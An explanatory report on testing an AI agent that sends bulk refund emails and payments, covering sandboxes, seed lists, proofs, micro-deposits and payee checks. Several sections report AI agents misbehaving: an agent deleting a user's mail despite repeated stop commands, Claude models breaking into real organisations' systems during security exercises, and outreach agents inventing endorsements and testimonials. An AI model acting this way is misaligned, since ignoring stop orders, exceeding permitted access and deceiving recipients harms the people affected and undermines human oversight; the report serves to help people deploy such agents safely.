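- Some amounts are in the wrong unit. Stripe expects dollar amounts in cents but yen amounts in whole yen, so an agent that multiplies every sum by 100 turns 3,000 yen into 300,000. The sandbox's payment record shows the larger sum.
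- The agent pays some customers twice. Stripe warns that a new record may not appear in search results immediately, and that repeating the request can create a duplicate. An agent that searches for its own payment, finds nothing and pays again could make this mistake in a sandbox too.
- The agent handles a rejected payment badly, for example by telling the customer that the money has arrived. The tester has to set off a rejection to see this.
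- The agent guesses a currency for the 800 customers whose records lack one.

The last fault appears only if some of the copied records are still missing a currency. A test on 20 invented customers, with every field filled in, would probably pass. A random sample of 20 real records would include at least one without a currency about a third of the time. Copying every record ensures that the test includes the incomplete ones, but the sandbox accepts $3,000 as readily as $20, so the results need the same automatic comparison as a queue of held entries.

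Copying real records is risky because test systems are often less well guarded than live ones. The retailer should replace names, addresses and account numbers but keep whatever makes the records hard to process, such as empty fields, duplicates and unusual alphabets. A masking program that also tidies the data removes the faults the test is meant to find.

A sandbox test will miss closed bank accounts, dead email addresses and any spam filter that rejects 40,000 similar emails sent in an afternoon. Some of those faults appear only in real delivery, which can be partly tested by sending to a seed list.

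### The toy inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, learned in February 2026 how little a small test can show. She had been using OpenClaw, the agent that sent Chris Boyd's 500 messages, on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested which emails to archive or delete and waited for her approval. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to make suggestions but do nothing until she said so.

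The agent started deleting emails. The programmer Simon Willison described a screenshot that shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. Meanwhile, the screenshot shows, the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail.

Yue's explanation was that her real inbox was too big. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a task exceeds the limit, software such as OpenClaw replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue said her instruction got lost in compaction. The toy inbox was small enough that this had never happened.

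Compaction is her own diagnosis, and it may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. Still, compaction is a known limitation, and it fits the difference between the two inboxes. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident.

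The retailer could run into the same problem. At 100 words a record, a sandbox test on 400 customers involves 40,000 words, which a current model can hold at once. The full list of 40,000 customers comes to four million words, so the software would probably have to summarise and could lose an instruction such as "leave out anyone without a currency" partway through, which the sandbox test would not show.

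The retailer should therefore run the whole job in the sandbox rather than stop at 400, since no customer can receive anything. But the provider may object to the volume. Stripe says its older test mode is not intended for load testing, and its sandboxes limit how quickly requests can arrive. The retailer could use its own simple stand-in for the full-length run and save Stripe's sandbox for a smaller test of the payment interface. It could also avoid much of the problem by having an ordinary program give the agent one record at a time, along with the full instructions.

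### Tests that reach real people

On 17 June 2021, the streaming service HBO Max accidentally sent part of its mailing list an email with the subject "Integration Test Email #1". An integration test checks that separate pieces of software work together, and the email's only text explained that the template was for such tests. HBO Max apologised and said that an intern had made the mistake. The email did little harm because it had no real content, but a more realistic test does more damage if it reaches real people. If the retailer's full-size test went out to real addresses, 40,000 people would read about refunds that nobody had paid, some of them for the wrong amount.

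Providers' documentation describes several ways a test can have effects outside a sandbox. By default, Stripe doesn't email customers from a sandbox, but staff can still send an invoice or receipt manually. If a customer record copied into the sandbox contains a real email address, that customer may get a receipt for a payment that never happened. Stripe's older test mode also shares some settings with the live account, so changing them during a test can affect real customers. Its newer sandboxes keep their settings separate.

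Using the wrong key is a bigger danger. According to Stax's *Test Environments*, the payment company's sandbox and live service share a web address, and only the key determines which one a program uses, so one wrong line in a configuration file could make a test pay real money. The key also determines the environment with Stripe, so a manager could be looking at the sandbox on Stripe's website while the agent works with a live key. Paddle's *Sandbox* describes a more cautious design, in which the test environment requires a separate account with its own credentials and data.

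Test data can reach a real company even when the test uses a reserved domain. From February 2020, Microsoft's Autodiscover, which finds mail settings for Outlook, directed example.com addresses to the mail servers of Sumitomo Electric, a Japanese manufacturer. *Microsoft mishandling example.com* (2026) traced the fault to an entry in Microsoft's own database. Anyone who set up a dummy example.com account in Outlook may have sent its test password to Sumitomo, which is a good reason never to use a real password in a test. The fault affected people setting up accounts, and ordinary email to example.com would still have failed. TechRadar's *Microsoft has finally fixed a bizarre issue that saw it reroute traffic* later reported the repair. Eastlake and Panitz had warned in 1999 that experimental software can escape from its test environment.

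### Agents that took the real internet for a simulation

On 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error by an outside partner had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and said it had found no others as serious in a search of about 481 million transcripts.

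*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic's September report, describes what the models did. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

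Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models honestly mistook real targets for simulated ones. It revised that view after testing Mythos 5 further. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, they classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently tell the difference, but by then it was committed to a plan that depended on the target being fake.

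At one point in the run, extra signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only after an unambiguous statement that the target was live, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Anthropic also reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the most recent text, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Yue's agent probably lost its instruction when software shortened the text, whereas Mythos 5 still had the reminder and followed it less often as more turns came after it.

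Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. An agent therefore needs information about what it is allowed to touch as well as what is real.

These cases differ greatly from refund emails. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests, and had told the models to break into something. It considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The account is Anthropic's own, although it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation. Still, a retailer can easily repeat the false statement that led to the incidents. If its staff write "this is a test and no emails will leave the system" but load the live key by mistake, the agent has less reason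 to hesitate over a $3,000 refund.

The incidents are also a reason to doubt sandbox tests of an agent's caution. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They might behave better on real systems, or they might convince themselves that those are simulated too. Passing a sandbox test is good evidence that an agent uses the right unit for yen, but much weaker evidence that it would stop and ask before making a strange payment to a real person.

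### How to seal it

The best-supported precaution is to block network connections from the test system, except to the few services the test needs. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the exercises as intended. *AuthorityLens* helps explain why removing the agent's "send" tool is not enough. One setting of the coding agent OpenCode blocks its built-in file editor but still allows it to run general commands. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could achieve the same 537 of their 599 outcomes with or without the editor. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, a setting that removed command access cut the number of achievable outcomes from 552 to 76. The study measured what agents could do rather than what they chose to do, which is the right measure when checking for leaks.

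Some tests need the open internet, so blocking network access protects less in those cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an exercise in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. Network rules also can't stop a real payment made with the wrong key at a company like Stax, because test and real payments go to the same address.

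The test should therefore have its own credentials, and the live ones should be stored where the agent can't read them. The evidence comes from providers' descriptions of how their keys work, not from experiments, but it is hard to dispute, because a Stripe test key can't move money even if the agent treats the account as live. The precaution also takes very little effort. Stripe's *Sandboxes* describes a command that lets a coding agent create an anonymous sandbox, including working keys, without registering an account. Stripe's test and live secret keys have different prefixes, so a small program can block the test if it finds a live key.

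For email, the retailer should add an allowlist, a list of the only addresses that the test system may write to. A program outside the agent rejects messages to any other address. Amazon similarly restricts new customers of its email service, who can at first write only to its simulator and to addresses they have verified. An allowlist would have stopped HBO Max's email, whatever the intern did. Nobody appears to have measured how often such lists prevent accidents. A permitted address may also forward to a whole department, so every entry should be a single mailbox that the retailer controls.

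Telling the agent that it is in a test should not count as a precaution. That statement was false in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and even a correct instruction can fade or get lost, as the reminders to Mythos 5 and Yue's request did. It may also spoil the test, since an agent that has read "none of this is real" may take risks that it wouldn't take with customers. The retailer should use the same instructions it plans to use for the real job, including the rule to stop when a currency is missing, and rely on the network rules, the keys and the allowlist to keep anything from getting out.

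## What does sending first to a seed list or to colleagues reveal?

A sandbox can't show what a real mail provider does with an email, or what a person notices on opening it. The retailer can learn about both before it writes to any customer, by sending the real email to test addresses first. Marketers call such a set of addresses a seed list, but they use the name for two different things:

- test mailboxes at Gmail, Yahoo, Microsoft and other providers, which show whether the email lands in the inbox or in the spam folder
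- colleagues who open the email and read it

Adobe, whose software runs mailings for large companies, uses "seed list" to mean either test mailboxes or colleagues who receive a message first. Its *Email Deliverability Power Pack* describes the mailboxes, and its *Use seed lists* describes the colleagues. A manager who hears that the seed test went well should ask which test it was, because an email can reach every inbox with the wrong amount in it.

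### Mailboxes that show where the email lands

A mail provider tells the sender whether it accepted an email, but not which folder it chose. Mailgun's *Inbox Placement* gives this as the reason for seed tests. Testing companies keep accounts at many providers and look up where a test email ended up. The retailer would proceed as follows:

1. It picks test mailboxes in the same proportions as its customers' addresses. If 45% of the customers use Gmail, Validity's *The Do’s and Don’ts of Seed Testing* recommends that 45% of the test mailboxes should too.
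2. It sends the finished refund email through its live mail service, from the address customers will see. The name and sum should be invented, since the mailboxes belong to another company.
3. The testing company reports, for each provider, how many copies reached the inbox, how many went to spam and how many disappeared.
4. If copies went to spam, staff check the links, the layout and the authentication records, which let a provider confirm that the email really comes from the retailer.
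5. They fix the problem and send again. They also leave the test mailboxes out of the campaign's statistics, because nobody behind them opens anything.

This test suits the retailer well because one of the big email providers could easily mistake the refund email for fraud and filter it, and a hundred test mailboxes would show that the same day.

The main weakness is that spam filters also consider how each recipient has treated the sender's earlier mail, and test mailboxes have no such history. Kumaran (2019) said in Google's announcement *Spam does not bring us joy* that Gmail personalises its spam protection to each user. Clea Moore, a product manager at Yahoo Mail, said in Twilio's *Ask the Expert* that users' behaviour (opening, clicking, reporting spam, deleting unread) carries significantly more weight than content or subject lines. Twilio's *How to use email seed list testing effectively*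 therefore warns that a test can cause needless panic as well as false confidence.

Spam Resource (2022), a blog whose author manages a seed-testing product, defends the method. In its example, one of ten subscribers reports the sender's mail as spam, one clicks on everything, and the other eight rarely react. For those eight, Gmail relies on the sender's general reputation, which is what test mailboxes measure. The blog uses the same reasoning to explain why a chief executive finds the company's newsletter in spam while the marketer who built it and clicked every link finds it in the inbox.

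The defence is reasonable for refund emails, since few customers habitually click on them. But neither Twilio nor Spam Resource compares test results with the folders where real subscribers' emails land, so the size of the error is unclear. It is safer to treat a bad result as a reason to investigate and a good one as weak reassurance.

Sending to test mailboxes also produces no spam reports. Yahoo advises senders to keep these reports below 0.1% of the emails that reach the inbox, and may filter or block a sender above 0.3%. If 4,000 of the retailer's customers use Yahoo and every email reaches the inbox, 13 reports would take the retailer over 0.3%, counting that mailing alone. About 80 of those customers would have a record without a currency, and a customer who reads a wildly wrong sum may well take the email for a scam.

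Adding too many test mailboxes to a mailing can count against the sender, because they never react to the message. Twilio gives the example of adding about 500 to a list of 5,000 people. That number would hardly matter in the full mailing to 40,000 customers, but it would exceed the number of real recipients in a first batch of 400.

### Colleagues who read the email

When colleagues receive their copies matters more than how many colleagues receive them. Cheetah Digital's *Proofing Groups*, the manual of another mailing system, distinguishes proofs, which go out before the launch, from seed copies, which go out as part of it. Adobe's seed copies also arrive with the customers' emails. A colleague who spots a wrong sum in a seed copy can at best stop the rest of the batch, so the retailer needs proofs to catch errors in time. Seed copies are useful as a record of what customers received,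 and the retailer can tell that its mailing list was stolen if a stranger starts writing to the seed addresses.

In a round of proofs, the mailing system fills in the email and sends it to a few colleagues. They open it on a phone and a computer, try the links, including the opt-out link, and check the images and text. Adobe's *Send proofs* advises sending a new proof after every change. People are good at noticing a greeting that sounds cold, a broken image, or a sentence that makes the refund sound like a prize.

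Adobe's *Preview and test your email* also makes the colleagues responsible for approving the personalisation. Whether they can do so depends on whose data fills the email. Adobe's seed addresses have no customer profiles of their own. A single test profile supplies the name, the sum and all other data for every address on a list, which can hold up to 300. Adobe sends each address every language version and every version in an experiment, but it doesn't send separate copies for conditional content (passages that appear only for some customers). So up to 300 colleagues could approve the email after seeing the same complete, invented record.

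In *Is there an alternative Seed List solution?*, a customer on Adobe's forum called the seed list feature unfit for purpose because one test profile per configuration couldn't show the variations in the company's emails. The customer's company had thousands of emails in circulation under 16 configurations.

A sender could instead fill each proof from the colleague's own record. Cheetah Digital usually advises against that, because staff records often lack fields that customers' records have. The retailer's twelve colleagues are also customers, and all twelve have a currency on file, so their proofs will look right however often the retailer sends them, even if other customers' records lack a currency.

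### Customers' records, delivered to colleagues

A better proof uses a real customer's data but is sent to a colleague instead of the customer. The colleague sees what the customer would have seen. Cheetah Digital and Adobe both offer this, with either chosen or randomly selected customers.

The settings need care. By default, Cheetah Digital picks one random customer and sends that customer's email to the whole group, so adding colleagues doesn't add records. Another setting produces up to 250 emails from different random customers. If a share p of the records is faulty and the system draws n of them at random, the chance that at least one proof shows the fault is

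1 − (1 − p)^n

For the retailer, p is 0.02.

| What the colleagues receive | Customer records used | Chance that the currency fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| Emails filled from their own complete records | None | 0% |
| One random customer's email, copied to all twelve | 1 | 2% |
| A different random customer's email for each of the twelve | 12 | 22% |
| Fifty random customers' emails | 50 | 64% |
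| Two hundred random customers' emails | 200 | 98% |
| Every customer's email | 40,000 | 100% |

These are the chances that the fault appears in at least one proof, but someone still has to notice it. If a colleague without the order history catches only half of the faulty emails, the chance of discovering the fault is 87% with 200 proofs and 39% with 50.

Random proofs are also poor at finding rare faults. If only 40 of the 40,000 records had a problem, 200 proofs would have an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and the retailer would need about 3,000 proofs for a 95% chance. Staff can improve the odds by choosing unusual records, such as those with the largest and smallest refunds, every currency, the longest names, or empty fields. Cheetah Digital lets them draw proofs from such a selection instead of the whole audience. One proof from a customer record without a currency would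 expose the retailer's fault, but staff would have to think of checking for empty fields.

Checking every email with a program doesn't depend on this kind of luck. The retailer can produce all 40,000 emails as proofs, because no outsider receives a proof. The program extracts the name, sum and currency from each finished email and compares them with the customer's record. If the record has no currency, the email should fail the check, because a program that skips what it can't compare would pass all 800 of these emails.

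Checking finished emails catches some faults that checking queue entries would miss, such as a yen sign that the mail service garbles. But sending 40,000 proofs to one office mailbox may exceed volume limits, and Cheetah Digital warns about the number of messages its larger setting can generate. The retailer could send a few hundred through the live service to an internal mailbox and the rest to a capture sink.

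#### What the proofs expose

These proofs expose customers' private information. Two hundred proofs sent to twelve colleagues put 2,400 copies of customers' emails into staff mailboxes, where people search them, forward them and forget about them. iPost's *Email Send Proofing* describes proofs built from real contact data, which staff can share with teams such as customer support, and a permission that controls who may receive them. Adobe lets users send such a proof to any address, even if the recipient doesn't use its software, so a typing error could show a stranger the details of a customer's refund.

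The retailer can reduce the exposure a good deal. The program can check all 40,000 emails, with people reading only the ones it flags plus a random sample. The readers should be staff who already handle refunds, working in one shared mailbox that the company empties afterwards. The retailer can mask names as it did for the sandbox, and it should disable the links, since an unsubscribe link in a proof may unsubscribe the actual customer.

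### When the agent writes every email afresh

Everything so far works best with a template, a fixed text with blanks for the name and the amount. The same record always produces the same email, so once a colleague has approved the wording, only the data can go wrong. An agent that composes each email from instructions may write something different every time, even for the same customer, so a colleague who checks one email learns little about the next.

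The formula above also becomes unreliable, because it assumes that the proofs are a fair sample of the batch. If the agent's writing gets worse as it goes along, the first 50 emails won't be representative.

AI Village is a project that gives AI agents their own computers, internet access, a group chat and a series of open-ended goals. In autumn 2025, four Claude models in the project tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. According to the project's own account, Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

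The emails to charities promoted an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and it turned the agents down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents about the refusal but added that the charity had validated the tool, which made it "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails. One agent wrote that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, when another agent had done that. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the refusal it received and had it in its notes, next to Sonnet's remark about social proof, but it too eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world.

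The second campaign offered a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcasters. This time the false claims did not start with a misread refusal. Most of the agents began truthfully and started making false claims after about 5 to 10 emails, but Sonnet 4.5 claimed from the start to have followed one recipient's channel "for years". In later emails, the agents invented testimonials, user numbers and teachers who used the game in class.

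A manager who read only the first five emails of the games campaign would have approved most of these agents. Checking five emails per agent before the rest are written would therefore be a poor test. The retailer should wait until the batch is finished and choose its proofs from all of it, including the end.

Tekofsky's account describes examples with approximate counts and is not an experiment, but it suggests that truthfulness varies by model. GPT-5 sent seven emails and made the same kind of claims, while the seven from Gemini 2.5 Pro were truthful. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. The project has since told its agents not to send unsolicited email, which includes the Christmas thank-you notes Willison wrote about.

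#### Why the claims grow

One possible cause is that a model tends to continue the pattern of what it has already written. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by having models do the simple task of keeping a running total over many turns. The more wrong answers they planted in the model's record of earlier turns, the more often it got turn 100 wrong. Larger models had the same problem, and removing the earlier turns reduced it. *Pigeonholing* (2026), which included the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its tests, suggests that earlier mistakes can also mislead models that would otherwise answer confidently.

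This only partly explains AI Village. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and the agents in AI Village did reason before they wrote. Adding numbers is also very different from promoting a product. A false claim in an agent's notes looks like a fact, and the agent has no particular reason to check it again.

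Giving the agent one record at a time, the precaution against lost instructions, probably helps here too if each email starts in a new session. But it is not enough if the agent can still see earlier texts. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote short descriptions of real data tools, which other agents read when choosing a tool. The writing agents were told only to get their tool chosen more often. Every round was a new session, but each writing agent saw all the current descriptions and how often each tool had been chosen.

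The descriptions accumulated more and more claims with all five models tested, but the number that the agent's own evidence contradicted depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the final descriptions averaged 4.7 contradicted claims for Amazon tools and 3.3 for Instagram tools. With the other four models, they averaged at most 0.8. The earlier descriptions served as a memory, and the goal of being chosen encouraged each addition.

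The retailer's agent has less reason to embellish a refund email, because it isn't selling anything. But an instruction such as "keep complaints low" could lead it to promise that the money will arrive by Friday, or that the customer can keep any excess.

### Limiting what can vary

The simplest remedy is to have the agent write one template instead of 40,000 emails. Staff edit and approve the template, and an ordinary program fills in each customer's details. Nothing the agent reads or makes up after that can reach a customer. Templates don't suit unusual cases, such as a customer who has died, but the retailer can hold those few emails for staff to handle.

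Fresh text does have commercial benefits. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) replaced Amazon's template-based search ads with ads that a model wrote for each search term. Clicks rose by 8% on phones and 9% on computers. Recipients may like the practice less. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) described a wave of promotional emails that agents had apparently customised for hundreds of strangers, and judged them worse than a uniform mailing because they were "fundamentally dishonest". A refund email gains little from extra clicks, so the retailer seems to have little reason to give up the template.

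If the retailer wants some variation between emails, it can limit what the agent varies. A program inserts the name, sum, currency and date, and the agent only chooses among approved sentences. With three openings, four explanations and two closings, colleagues approve nine sentences and the agent can build 24 different emails. Colleagues should read all 24, because two sentences that are harmless on their own can contradict each other. A looser rule would let the agent write one sentence of its own, with no numbers, promises or names of other organisations. A program can enforce the ban on numbers exactly. The ban on naming organisations would have stopped the claims about Heifer, but not the invented teachers.

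If the agent writes freely, something has to check every email, and filters for the obvious risks don't catch every error. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports a trial of sales chatbots on 100 websites, run by the company that makes one of them. A filter compared prices, discounts and policy statements with each site's data before the customer saw them. Auditors still found unsupported claims in 0.56% of the messages from a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, and three offers it had no authority to make. The company's own specially trained model had a rate of 0.15% and made no such offers. Sales chats differ from refund notices, but in 40,000 emails, the first rate would mean about 224 with an unsupported claim and the second about 60.

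A second model can look for claims that no filter anticipates, but results so far are mixed. In Amazon's case, people reviewed 150,000 model-written ads and rejected 2.79%, mostly as irrelevant or too specific; about one rejection in seven was for an exaggerated claim. Liu and colleagues compared these decisions with an automatic check that combined fixed rules and a model acting as judge. The two agreed on 89.57% of the ads, but the automatic check passed more than half of the ads that people had rejected (1.53% of all ads). It also rejected some that people had accepted (8.90% of all ads).

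Stricter settings cut the missed rejects to 0.97% of all ads, but the check then turned down 35% that people thought fine. For the retailer, that would mean more than 14,000 good emails waiting for someone to read them. In a spot check, 29% of the human rejections and 3% of the human acceptances were mistakes. Whether an ad is relevant is also less clear-cut than whether a refund email states the right sum, so a judge with the customer's record and a short list of permitted facts may do better on the emails.

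Whatever the method, the retailer must send the exact copies that passed and not have the agent write them again when sending.

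## What does a penny payment prove before a large one?

A penny payment shows that money sent to a particular account arrives there. If the right person confirms it, the sender also knows that this person can see the account. The test doesn't show whether the next payment will be for the right amount or go to the same account.

### Two ways to test a US bank account

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) network carries wages, bill payments and refunds between US bank accounts. Nacha, the association that writes its rules, provides for two kinds of test.

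A prenotification, or prenote, is a payment message for zero dollars. EPCOR's *ACH Quick Reference Guide for Corporate Users* (2019), in an edition updated for the 2026 rules, describes how it works:

1. The sender's bank passes the prenote through the network to the customer's bank.
2. The customer's bank must check that the account number is valid. If it isn't, the bank returns the prenote or sends a notice with the correction.
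3. If neither comes back, the sender may start real payments on the third banking day after the prenote settles. A prenote that settles on a Monday allows a payment on Thursday.

Nacha's *Account Validation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) confirms that a sender who has heard nothing by the end of the return period can assume the account is open and accepts payments. That is reasonable, because the customer's bank has to check the number and respond if something is wrong with it. But the bank doesn't have to check who owns the account, so the retailer will also hear nothing if it has one digit wrong and the number belongs to a stranger.

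Real ACH payments have the same gap. According to EPCOR, the receiving bank may go by the account number and ignore the name. The Illinois General Assembly's *Misdescription of beneficiary* also allows a bank to rely on the number if it doesn't know that the name and number refer to different people.

A micro-entry is a real payment of less than $1. Nacha's *Micro-Entries (Phase 1)*, a rule in force since September 2022, sets these conditions:

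- The payment carries the description "ACCTVERIFY" and a company name that the customer will recognise.
- The customer must authorise it first. The sender can keep the exact amount secret but has to explain what the payment is for and roughly how large it will be.
- The sender may take the money back with a matching debit, but never more than it sent, and it must send both at the same time.
- Real payments can't start until the sender has finished validating the amounts.

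Suppose the retailer sends a customer 17 cents and 42 cents. The customer looks at the bank statement and types both amounts into the retailer's website. Someone guessing two amounts between 1 and 99 cents would have one chance in 9,801, so a correct answer is good evidence that the customer can see the account. It doesn't prove the customer owns the account, since a bookkeeper or a thief with the customer's banking password could see the amounts too.

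### Why silence is not a pass

Under Nacha's rules, if the customer never confirms a micro-entry, verification is incomplete and the sender may not start real payments, even if the bank doesn't return the entry within two days. In 2020, Nacha still allowed senders to assume that an unreturned test payment had reached a valid account.

The stricter rule makes sense because a stranger who finds 17 cents in their account has little reason to report it. If the money has gone to the wrong person, the sender should therefore expect to hear nothing.

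An agent can easily mistake the absence of an error for success, because its payment tool usually returns "accepted" within seconds. That response means only that the bank or payment company has received the instruction. The customer's bank has until the start of business on the second banking day after settlement to return the payment. An agent that sends a penny at 10:00, sees no error and sends $3,000 at 10:01 has tested little more than its own connection to the bank. Waiting two days would show that the account isn't closed, but not that it belongs to the right person.

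The retailer's software should therefore record each test as confirmed, failed or waiting, and release a refund only after the test is confirmed. A program outside the agent should compare the customer's answer with the amounts sent, because an agent that knows the amounts and can fill in the answer might do so just to finish the job. The retailer can't count on the network to enforce the wait, because Nacha doesn't require the sender's bank to check that files comply with it.

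#### Testing 40,000 accounts

Micro-entries to all 40,000 customers would cost $12,000 at 30 cents each, unless the retailer took the money back. A bigger problem is that customers would have to take the time to answer. If a quarter of them never did, 10,000 refunds would be held up, and the average refund is only $25. Each test also sends customers one more unexpected message about money. *Phase 2 of Micro-Entries Rule is Effective March 17* (Kahn, 2023) quotes a Nacha director's reminder that micro-entries "are real payments" however small they are.

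For most US customers, a prenote is the better choice because it costs little and they don't have to do anything. The retailer can skip it for accounts it has paid recently. Since June 2024, under Nacha's *Minor Rules Topics*, senders can also use prenotes to recheck accounts that have been inactive for a while. Micro-entries are worth the trouble for unusually large refunds and for customers who have just changed their bank details.

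A program should also check the whole list before any test goes out. Nacha's *Micro-Entries* (2022) recommends watching for one account number under several customers, including versions with extra zeros. This is meant to catch fraud, but it would also reveal that the agent had copied one customer's account number into fifty records, an error that would have passed all fifty prenotes.

### Name checks that move no money

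Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer Verification of Payee, a service that checks the payee's name against the account number before any money moves. The payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank, which compares them with its own records. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible answers. The last column shows how the retailer could handle each one.

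| Answer | What the payer learns | Handling in a bulk job |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account | Release the payment if the amount has passed its own checks |
| Close match | The name that the payee's bank has on file | Hold it until someone has compared the two names |
| No match | The name doesn't fit the account | Hold it and contact the customer |
| Verification not possible | Nothing about the owner | Hold it or use another test |

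The European scheme treats "verification not possible" more like a failure, whereas an agent might treat it like "no error returned". According to the Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025), the payer must receive the same additional information as after "no match".

If the retailer's record says Jan Novak and the bank reports a close match with Jana Novak, an agent trying to clear the batch could copy the bank's version into the record and check again. The second check would report a match, but the account might still belong to Jan's sister. Only staff should be able to change a name after a close match.

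The service is also only advisory. Banco de España stresses that the account number still determines where the money goes. A payer who ignores a warning can send money to a stranger, and the bank won't be responsible for the mistake.

#### What the early figures show

Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, runs one of these services for banks in Latvia and elsewhere. Its *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports 57.4 million requests from October 2025 through February 2026. In a survey that February, 68% of people in Latvia said they had noticed name checks when making a transfer, and half of those said the checks had helped prevent incorrect transfers.

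The number of requests shows that the system can handle heavy use, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the system catches. The survey is more relevant, but it relies on respondents' judgement, and someone who abandons a payment after a warning may never find out whether the account was right. The same problem affects a larger figure from Australia, which has a similar service. Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026) reports that customers of one bank abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a "no match" result.

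French figures suggest that many warnings are false alarms. *Verification of Payee*, by Cazenave and Hollette of the French bank Natixis, reports 66% match, 13% close match, 19% no match and 2% no answer for December and January. It is hard to believe that nearly one transfer in five was going to the wrong person. Cazenave and Hollette point to inconsistent names as a cause. Even the official slip on which a French bank prints a company's account details sometimes shows a name that differs from the legal one.

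At the French rates, 7,600 of the retailer's 40,000 refunds would come back as "no match", 5,200 as "close match" and 800 without an answer. Reviewing these at two minutes each would take staff more than 450 hours. The retailer's real rates could be quite different, since the French data came mostly from individuals and single payments. But a company may be tempted to switch the check off to avoid so many warnings, and Banco de España notes that the check is optional for businesses' bulk files.

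A better approach is to run the check well before the payment date, pay the customers whose details match, and ask the others to confirm their name and account. Banks' bulk-file procedures let a payer cancel the doubtful payments and send the rest. The retailer could save the most staff time by starting with large refunds and recently changed accounts.

Chrystel-Anne Pomel, an anti-fraud coordinator whose comment appears with Cazenave and Hollette, warns that even a match between name and account can give a false sense of security. Fraudsters already tell companies that the check works better for individuals, so the company should name a supplier's finance director as the payee. If the fraudster supplies both the name and the account, the two can match.

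### A test to one address, a payment to another

On 19 December 2025, a cryptocurrency trader lost almost $50 million despite making a successful test payment. The money was in USDT, a digital token worth about a dollar. Bitquery's *Address poisoning on Ethereum* reconstructed the sequence from public records (times in UTC):

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:06 | The trader sent 50 USDT to the right address, which began 0xbaf4 and ended f8b5 |
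| 15:10 | A scammer made a transfer of zero USDT appear in the trader's history, addressed to a lookalike that began 0xbaff and ended f8b5 |
| 15:20 | The lookalike address sent the trader half a cent |
| 15:32 | The trader sent 49,999,950 USDT to the lookalike |

The trader had apparently copied the address from the wallet's transaction history. The scam, called address poisoning, works because anyone can add a line to another person's history by sending a tiny amount or faking a transfer, and because wallets usually show only the first and last few characters of an address. In about three seconds, a scammer can generate an address with the same first and last characters as the original, which makes the two easy to confuse.

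The trader's 50 USDT test verified the recipient's address, but the second payment went to a different one. If the trader had phoned to ask whether the test payment had arrived, the recipient would have said yes.

According to Bitquery, the trader's wallet had sent about $400 million to the correct address in fourteen payments since December 2023, each preceded by a 50 USDT test. This routine may have helped the scammer by creating a new transaction to imitate. In another case in August 2026, a fake transfer appeared twelve seconds after a test payment of about 115 USDT and copied its exact amount. Thirteen minutes later, the victim sent nearly $40,000 to the fake address.

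Such large losses are rare, but the attack is common. Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, found 270 million attempts against 17 million victims on two networks over two years. Of these attempts, 6,633 succeeded, and losses totaled at least $83.8 million. Bitquery later found a median theft of $300 on Ethereum alone in the year to July 2026. Guan and Li (2024), in *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack*, found that the main targets were people who had just sent legitimate transfers, which includes anyone who makes a test payment.

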